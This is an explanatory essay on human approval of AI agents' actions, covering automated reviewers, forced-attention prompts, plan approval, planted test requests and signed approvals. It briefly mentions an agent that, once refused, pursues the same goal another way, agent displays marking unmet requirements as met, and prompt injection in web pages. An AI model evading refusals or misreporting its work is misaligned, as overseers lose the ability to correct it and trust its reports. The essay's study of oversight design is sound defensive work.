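The user never sees the dangerous actions that the automated reviewer misses. At a miss rate of 17%, a person who would catch more than 83% of dangerous requests by hand is better off without the reviewer. Few people seem to be that careful for long, but some may be when they handle only a few important actions.

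Anthropic's customers seem to draw roughly this line. Vorwerck interviewed users at three companies, who were presumably pleased with the product. Chad Kunsman of Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews any comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people.

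### Where automated review is the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans. Companies on Enterprise plans, and people using Claude through its API or a cloud provider, initially had to switch it on themselves. Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too, with advance notice to company administrators.

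In Codex, the user remains the default reviewer.

### Should routine approval go?

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks companies rely too much on people approving what agents do. In Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, he compares an employee who approves several actions a minute with hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Nobody notices the decline in attention because most careless approvals do no harm. He also warns that an agent refused without explanation tends to pursue the same goal another way. Amazon got better results when it told the agent why, for example that an action would affect a live system.

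Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end", according to Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*. Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, and the logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf. People step in only where they are needed, and agents that can delete databases or transfer money work within much tighter limits. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says an agent should have no more permissions than the employee it works for. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do.

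In December 2026 Amazon announced Greenlight, a product that turns a company's written rules into formal logic and checks an agent's actions against them. AWS, which has a commercial interest in the product, claims that this leaves no way for an agent to break a rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. Even if that's true, the checks can't show whether the rules cover everything the company cares about. If nobody thought to forbid deleting colleagues' branches, the agent could delete them and still pass every check. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that customers should have independent ways to test such controls when the same provider supplies the infrastructure, the agents' software and the security.

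Amazon also still relies on human approval. In March 2026, it began requiring a senior engineer to sign off on all AI-assisted code from junior and mid-level colleagues, after outages that an internal briefing linked partly to AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The rule is compatible with Brandwine's argument, since reviewing a finished change is a bigger and rarer decision than approving each command. But if those colleagues use AI for most of their work, the senior engineers could soon have too much to review.

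A deeper objection is that a model's verdict isn't the user's consent. An approval prompt lets people catch mistakes, but it also lets them make their own choices. In the August experiment, half of the people with automated review agreed to $12 of travel insurance and half refused, so a reviewer that gave the same verdict each time would have been wrong for half of them. Wu and colleagues found people almost evenly divided over whether an assistant should share their account credentials. A reviewer can assess whether an action is likely to be destructive, but on questions like these it needs information about what the particular user wants.

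Brandwine's side has a good reply: a reflexive click isn't meaningful consent either. Replacing it with a competent model loses very little when the action is routine and nearly everyone would agree to it. Inside a company, the employee at the keyboard often isn't the right person to consent anyway, because the data belongs to the company or its customers, so it makes sense for the company to set the limits. The reply is much weaker for people using an agent on their own email and bank account. They have no security team to set limits for them, and they can't use a log of the agent's actions to retrieve a message it shouldn't have sent.

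Both sides want people to approve some actions but not all of them. IBM, in a partnership with the login company Auth0 and the security key maker Yubico, proposes letting agents do routine work on their own and requiring verified human approval for chosen categories of action, such as large payments. All three companies would profit from that arrangement, but Anthropic's customers have settled on roughly the same one by themselves. The two sides disagree mostly about which actions need approval, and the answer varies by user and by task.

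## Making the remaining prompts harder to approve blindly

However much a system handles by itself, some requests will still reach a person, such as requests to send a contract or delete a database. Designers have tried forcing people to look at the important part of a prompt, asking at better moments, and showing better evidence. They could also test reviewers or require stronger proof of who approved. Each of these methods addresses only some causes of blind consent.

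### Forced attention

Changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, but people can still click through without reading it. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested dialogs that blocked the risky button until the person had waited or interacted with the most important line of text. In one version, people had to sweep the mouse across the line, and in another they had to retype it without pasting. They could always refuse immediately.

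In the first experiment, 2,277 people were reviewing online games when a website asked them to install what looked like a Microsoft plug-in. Some saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation".

| Dialog | Installed, real publisher | Installed, fake publisher | Installed, and couldn't identify the fake publisher afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 51% |
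| Publisher in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 32% |
| Highlighting and a five-second wait | 60% | 31% | 15% |
| Mouse sweep | 56% | 36% | 26% |
| Retyping | 60% | 32% | 8% |

With the ordinary dialog, the fake name made almost no difference. Retyping roughly halved the installations from the fake publisher and hardly affected the real one, which is what a good prompt should do. (The mouse sweep pointed the same way, but its effect wasn't statistically significant.)

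Still, making people read a prompt doesn't ensure that they judge it well. Of the 96 people who had to retype the fake name, 31 went on to install the software, and 23 of those 31 could pick out the name afterwards, so they had read it and installed the software anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often explained that their antivirus software made them feel safe. The other eight couldn't identify "Miicr0s0ft" a few minutes after typing it.

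Longer waits looked less useful in a second experiment, in which a game asked either for access to every file on the computer or for harmless permission to store a cookie. Lengthening the wait from five to ten seconds cut approvals of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, but it also cut approvals of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. The extra delay seems to have put people off instead of helping them tell the requests apart. With retyping, only 2 of 28 people (7%) approved the dangerous request, but only 7 of 30 (23%) approved the harmless one, compared with 57% of those who saw the ordinary dialog. These groups were small, so the percentages are rough.

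### Does it survive repetition?

A design that works once might fail on the fiftieth prompt. In the third experiment, mentioned earlier, 872 people saw a dialog many times before its message changed to tell them to press "No". At most 20% obeyed the first time with dialogs that didn't force attention, compared with between 44% and 74% with the forced designs. Retyping worked best. The yellow-on-black text, which had done well when it was new, was barely better than the ordinary dialog.

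*Harder to Ignore?*, the follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, varied the number of repetitions. Some of the forced designs became less effective with repetition, as the ordinary dialog did, but the two that made people interact with the text itself did not. This is strong evidence that people habituate less to an action directed at the key fact than to a delay or an animation.

In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the mouse-sweep test with money at stake. In their online study of 1,236 people, each correct answer earned a small bonus, while wrongly clicking through a warning wiped out everything earned so far. The researchers paid everyone the maximum afterwards. Repetition and dialog design both mattered again, and people made fewer mistakes when they stood to lose money. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers, who had nothing to lose, did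 worse than real users would.

Busse and colleagues report that in the earlier work, retyping stayed slow however often people did it. The first mouse sweep took a median of 37 seconds, but practice cut that to under five, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues put the lasting extra delay at 3 to 4 seconds. At 100 prompts a day, that delay would total five to seven minutes, mostly spent on harmless requests. A mouse gesture would also exclude people who don't use a mouse.

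The harder problem for agents is deciding which words people should retype. For a payment, the obvious choice is the recipient or the amount, and for a deletion, it is the number of records. But retyping `npm test` wouldn't show that someone had considered whether to run it. Forced attention suits rare requests whose danger can be stated in one line. If every shell command required it, people would have another reason to turn the prompts off.

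### Approving a plan

A system can also ask about a whole task at once. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft that operates a web browser, shows its plan before it starts and lets the user edit it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes how someone buying museum tickets could tell the system to use the museums' official websites instead of resellers. Magentic-UI still asks for separate approval before an action it can't reverse, such as the payment.

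Plan approval replaces many prompts with one, so it reduces habituation and the total effort of reading them. The single prompt also appears while the user is thinking about the task, which may be partly why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans.

But an agent writes its plan before it has seen the files and websites involved. When Magentic-UI compared ticket prices for the Seattle Aquarium, it consistently assumed that the user lived outside Washington state, apparently because claiming residency meant ticking a box. For the city's children's museum, whose prices were all on one page, it assumed that the user lived in the state. Few users would think to specify this in advance. An attacker's instructions in a web page won't appear in the plan either, because the agent hasn't read the page yet.

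An approved plan is better treated as a limit on what the system may do than as blanket permission. If the user approved a plan to email summary totals to an auditor, the system should check the attachment against that plan before sending it, and ask again if it contains raw invoices.

### Choosing when to ask

A system can ask for approval once at the start, at every step, or at some points in between, and the last option requires deciding when to ask. For *When Should Users Check?*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. People typically looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work. The longer the agent had run unchecked, the more there was to search and redo.

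The researchers turned this into a calculation. In simplified form, the expected time for a stretch of work is

time to check + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to explain the correction + time to redo the work)

plus the time for whatever remains of the task. If every step has a 10% chance of error, a check after five steps finds something wrong 41% of the time, while a check after ten finds something wrong 65% of the time and has a longer trail behind it. Checking more often adds to the first term and shrinks the rest. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected total, and it can use a different error rate for each step.

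In the test, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time with scheduled checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the scheduled checks. The test made only that comparison, so it doesn't show that the schedule beats a prompt at every step or simpler rules for when to ask.

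The model also leaves out most of what makes an approval a safeguard. It assumes that users can tell whether the agent has made a mistake whenever it asks, although people in the first study failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. It also assumes that there are no attackers and that any mistake can be fixed by taking the time to redo the step, but redoing a step doesn't unsend an email. A designer could use Zhou and colleagues' schedule for reversible work and put a fixed check immediately before any irreversible step, whatever the schedule recommends.

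### A clearer display that didn't catch more errors

Better evidence should make people who read a prompt more likely to spot a danger. In the four-interface experiment by Hossain and colleagues, showing more facts reduced unsafe approvals. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a different kind of display and got a less encouraging result.

The researchers first watched 12 people use Magentic-UI's ordinary record of its steps, which many found long and repetitive. One person had asked for a pizza and extras. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the browser showed only two. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and set out the agent's assumptions, with links to the supporting screenshots.

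Another 12 people, all employees of a large technology company, judged whether the agent's answers were right. Each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. When people caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. Accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77% (37 of 48).

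The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. When people missed an error, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The sample is tiny and the uncertainty wide, but saving 40 seconds doesn't justify a display that makes people more confident in their mistakes.

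The green check marks are the most likely cause. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met got a green mark. Hossain and colleagues instead built their consequence statements from a recorder that doesn't rely on the agent's account. Comparing the studies can't confirm this explanation because they also differ in other ways, with one concerning finished answers and the other pending actions. Still, it would be unwise to put a check mark in an approval prompt unless something other than the agent has done the checking.

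### Watching an agent work

Live supervision seems to offer even more evidence, because the person can see every click. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. Twenty-two people did eight online tasks themselves and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal.

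Supervised tasks went better on the whole. People avoided the pre-ticked box 80% of the time when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. The paper's text reports improvement on 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows 10 better, 4 unchanged and 2 worse.

It isn't clear how much the supervisors helped. When the researchers had tested Operator alone, it avoided the manipulation in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Supervised runs avoided the manipulation at least 90% of the time in those 11 tasks, but between 25% and 82% of the time in the five where Operator had asked for a decision. The individual percentages are imprecise, with about 11 people per task, but people did worst on the decisions the agent had left to them, which is worrying for anyone relying on approval prompts.

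Watching the agent also caused problems. People tended to follow its path and ignore the rest of the page. One said the agent had clicked an option and "I did not even see other ones." Eight of the 22 described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made its choices. Tang and colleagues recommend putting the reasons on the page itself and showing which alternatives the agent considered. That addresses the divided attention, but if the agent writes the reasons, it brings back the problem of the misleading tick.

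### Planting test requests

Dangerous requests are still rare with any of these displays. Airport security has the same problem and deals with it partly by showing operators fake threats. Threat image projection software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray scans of real bags. After the operator flags or misses a picture, the software reveals that it was a test. Operators therefore see threats more often, and supervisors can measure how many each operator catches.

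The best reason to expect this to work is a set of laboratory experiments from 2007, in which Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop volunteers from missing rare targets. Most failed, but brief practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped, and volunteers stayed willing to report targets after they became rare again. It is much harder to establish whether test images help operators catch real bombs, because real bombs are too rare to count and nobody records the ones that get through.

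A company using agents could plant tests as in Anthropic's experiment, by changing only the text of a prompt, and immediately tell its staff whether they had passed. Busse and colleagues found that people briefly behaved differently after first losing their bonus. The effect was small, but it suggests that people notice feedback that carries a penalty.

Suppose one prompt in 100 is a test, and a reviewer who misses it has to go through a ten-minute review. If reading reveals the danger half the time, the tests alone make it worth spending up to 0.01 × 0.5 × 600 seconds, or 3 seconds, on every prompt. Tests therefore make dangerous prompts less rare and also give reviewers a reason to spend time reading, because they can avoid losing more of their own time later. Tests don't help someone who reads the command and can't understand it.

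Measuring each person's catch rate would be slow. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day would see ten tests in four working weeks. If they caught five, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

The main danger is that people learn to spot the tests. If every planted command deletes a whole disk, reviewers will get very good at noticing such commands, and their scores will rise while they go on approving emails to the wrong client. Good tests have to resemble overreach, honest mistakes and prompt injection in the reviewer's actual work, which takes effort and some knowledge of what the reviewer asked for. The training hasn't worked if people improve only on familiar tests, so it would also help to hold some kinds of test back and use them only for measurement, much as Apollo Research checked auto mode against attacks that Anthropic had never received.

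Another risk is that someone who refuses a real attack may assume it was a test and tell nobody. The system has to identify each test as soon as the person responds, so that a refusal without that message prompts an investigation. Such tests make more sense for a company with staff who approve actions all day than for one person with an email assistant.

### Proving who approved

A click on an approval button is poor evidence of who clicked. Some agents operate the whole screen and could in principle press the button themselves, as could malware or a colleague at an unlocked laptop. Approval on a separate device solves this problem. The system sends a digest of the exact action to the person's phone or to a security key, a small device that holds a private key. The person unlocks the phone or touches the security key, and the device signs the digest. The agent can't produce that signature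 because it never has the private key.

Verified approvals are useful for a bank transfer because they show that a particular employee approved this amount to this account, and that nobody has changed either since. IBM, Auth0 and Yubico would profit from the verified approvals they propose, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

As with a wallet, the signature shows whose key approved the action, but not whether that person understood it. Most security keys have no screen, so the person relies on whatever the computer displays. A phone can show the recipient and the amount, which helps if the text comes from the system making the payment rather than from the agent. But Bybit's executives had separate devices with screens and apparently didn't use them to check. Attackers can also send repeated requests to a separate device, which number matching was meant to stop, so requests should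 be rare enough that an unexpected one seems odd.

A second approver checks the first person's judgement as well as their identity, but the check might be weak. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, they would together catch only about 25% by the formula used for Bybit's signers, and fewer if each relied on the other. The second person is more useful doing a different job, such as ringing the supplier on a number already on file to confirm new bank details. This takes another person's time and adds a delay, and that person may know less about what the user wanted.

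Better proof can also harm the approver, because a signed record of a blind approval makes it easy to blame someone who never had enough information. Tang and colleagues want the record to include what the agent inspected and which options it considered, and they want developers and companies to decide beforehand who is liable.

### Ten actions, sorted

The earlier formula for whether reading is worthwhile can also help decide which actions deserve a prompt. Suppose reading a request takes 30 seconds and reveals a danger, if there is one, half the time. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a prompt is worthwhile only when a wrong approval would do harm equivalent to more than about 167 hours of work. If one in 100 is dangerous, perhaps because the agent has just read a stranger's web page, the threshold is under two hours.

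The allocation below is for a small company whose agent has a sandbox. The losses are rough judgements.

| Action | Possible loss | Can it be undone? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files in the project folder | Low | Nothing changes | Runs freely |
| Edit files in the project folder | Low | Yes, if the system saves a copy first | Runs freely |
| Run the project's tests | Low inside the sandbox | Usually | Runs freely, without network access or passwords |
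| Install a software package | High if it is malicious | Stolen secrets can't be recovered | Rule: allow listed packages at fixed versions, refuse others |
| Send a meeting time to a known contact | Low | No, but easy to correct | Rule: allow known contacts, without attachments |
| Use a password it happened to find | High | Often not | Rule: refuse |
| Delete branches from a shared server | Days of colleagues' work | Sometimes | Person: show each branch, its owner and its last change |
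| Email a client's file to an outsider | High | No | Person: show the address and where the file's contents came from |
| Pay a new supplier | Up to the full amount | Rarely | Person: retype the amount and confirm on a separate device; above a limit, a colleague checks the bank details |
| Delete records from a live database | Very high | Only with a working backup | Two people: approve the exact records, with an expiry time |

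Reversibility matters as much as the size of the loss. A message with the wrong meeting time can't be unsent, but correcting it takes a minute, so a prompt would waste more time than it saved. A rule could replace the prompt for deleting shared branches if the server kept deleted branches for a month. Making an action reversible is often better than improving its prompt, because users can then undo a mistake even if they approved it without reading.

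Some rows depend on who is using the agent. Tang and colleagues' participants were happy for an agent to fill in forms or look things up, but they wanted to make purchases and other choices with lasting consequences themselves, even when the agent might have chosen well. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), blind people who tried agents for operating desktop software asked to be involved when a step was ambiguous, consequential or difficult to verify. They can't glance at a form to check that the agent filled it in correctly, as a sighted user can, so they may want the agent to stop and explain that step. The allocation for blind users should leave more decisions to the person, with descriptions that a screen reader can read aloud.

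If the last four kinds of action came up five times a day in total, reading the prompts at the pace of Hossain and colleagues' consequence-based interface would take just under three minutes. Confirming payments and consulting a second person would take more time, but still far less than the 55 minutes needed for 100 prompts.
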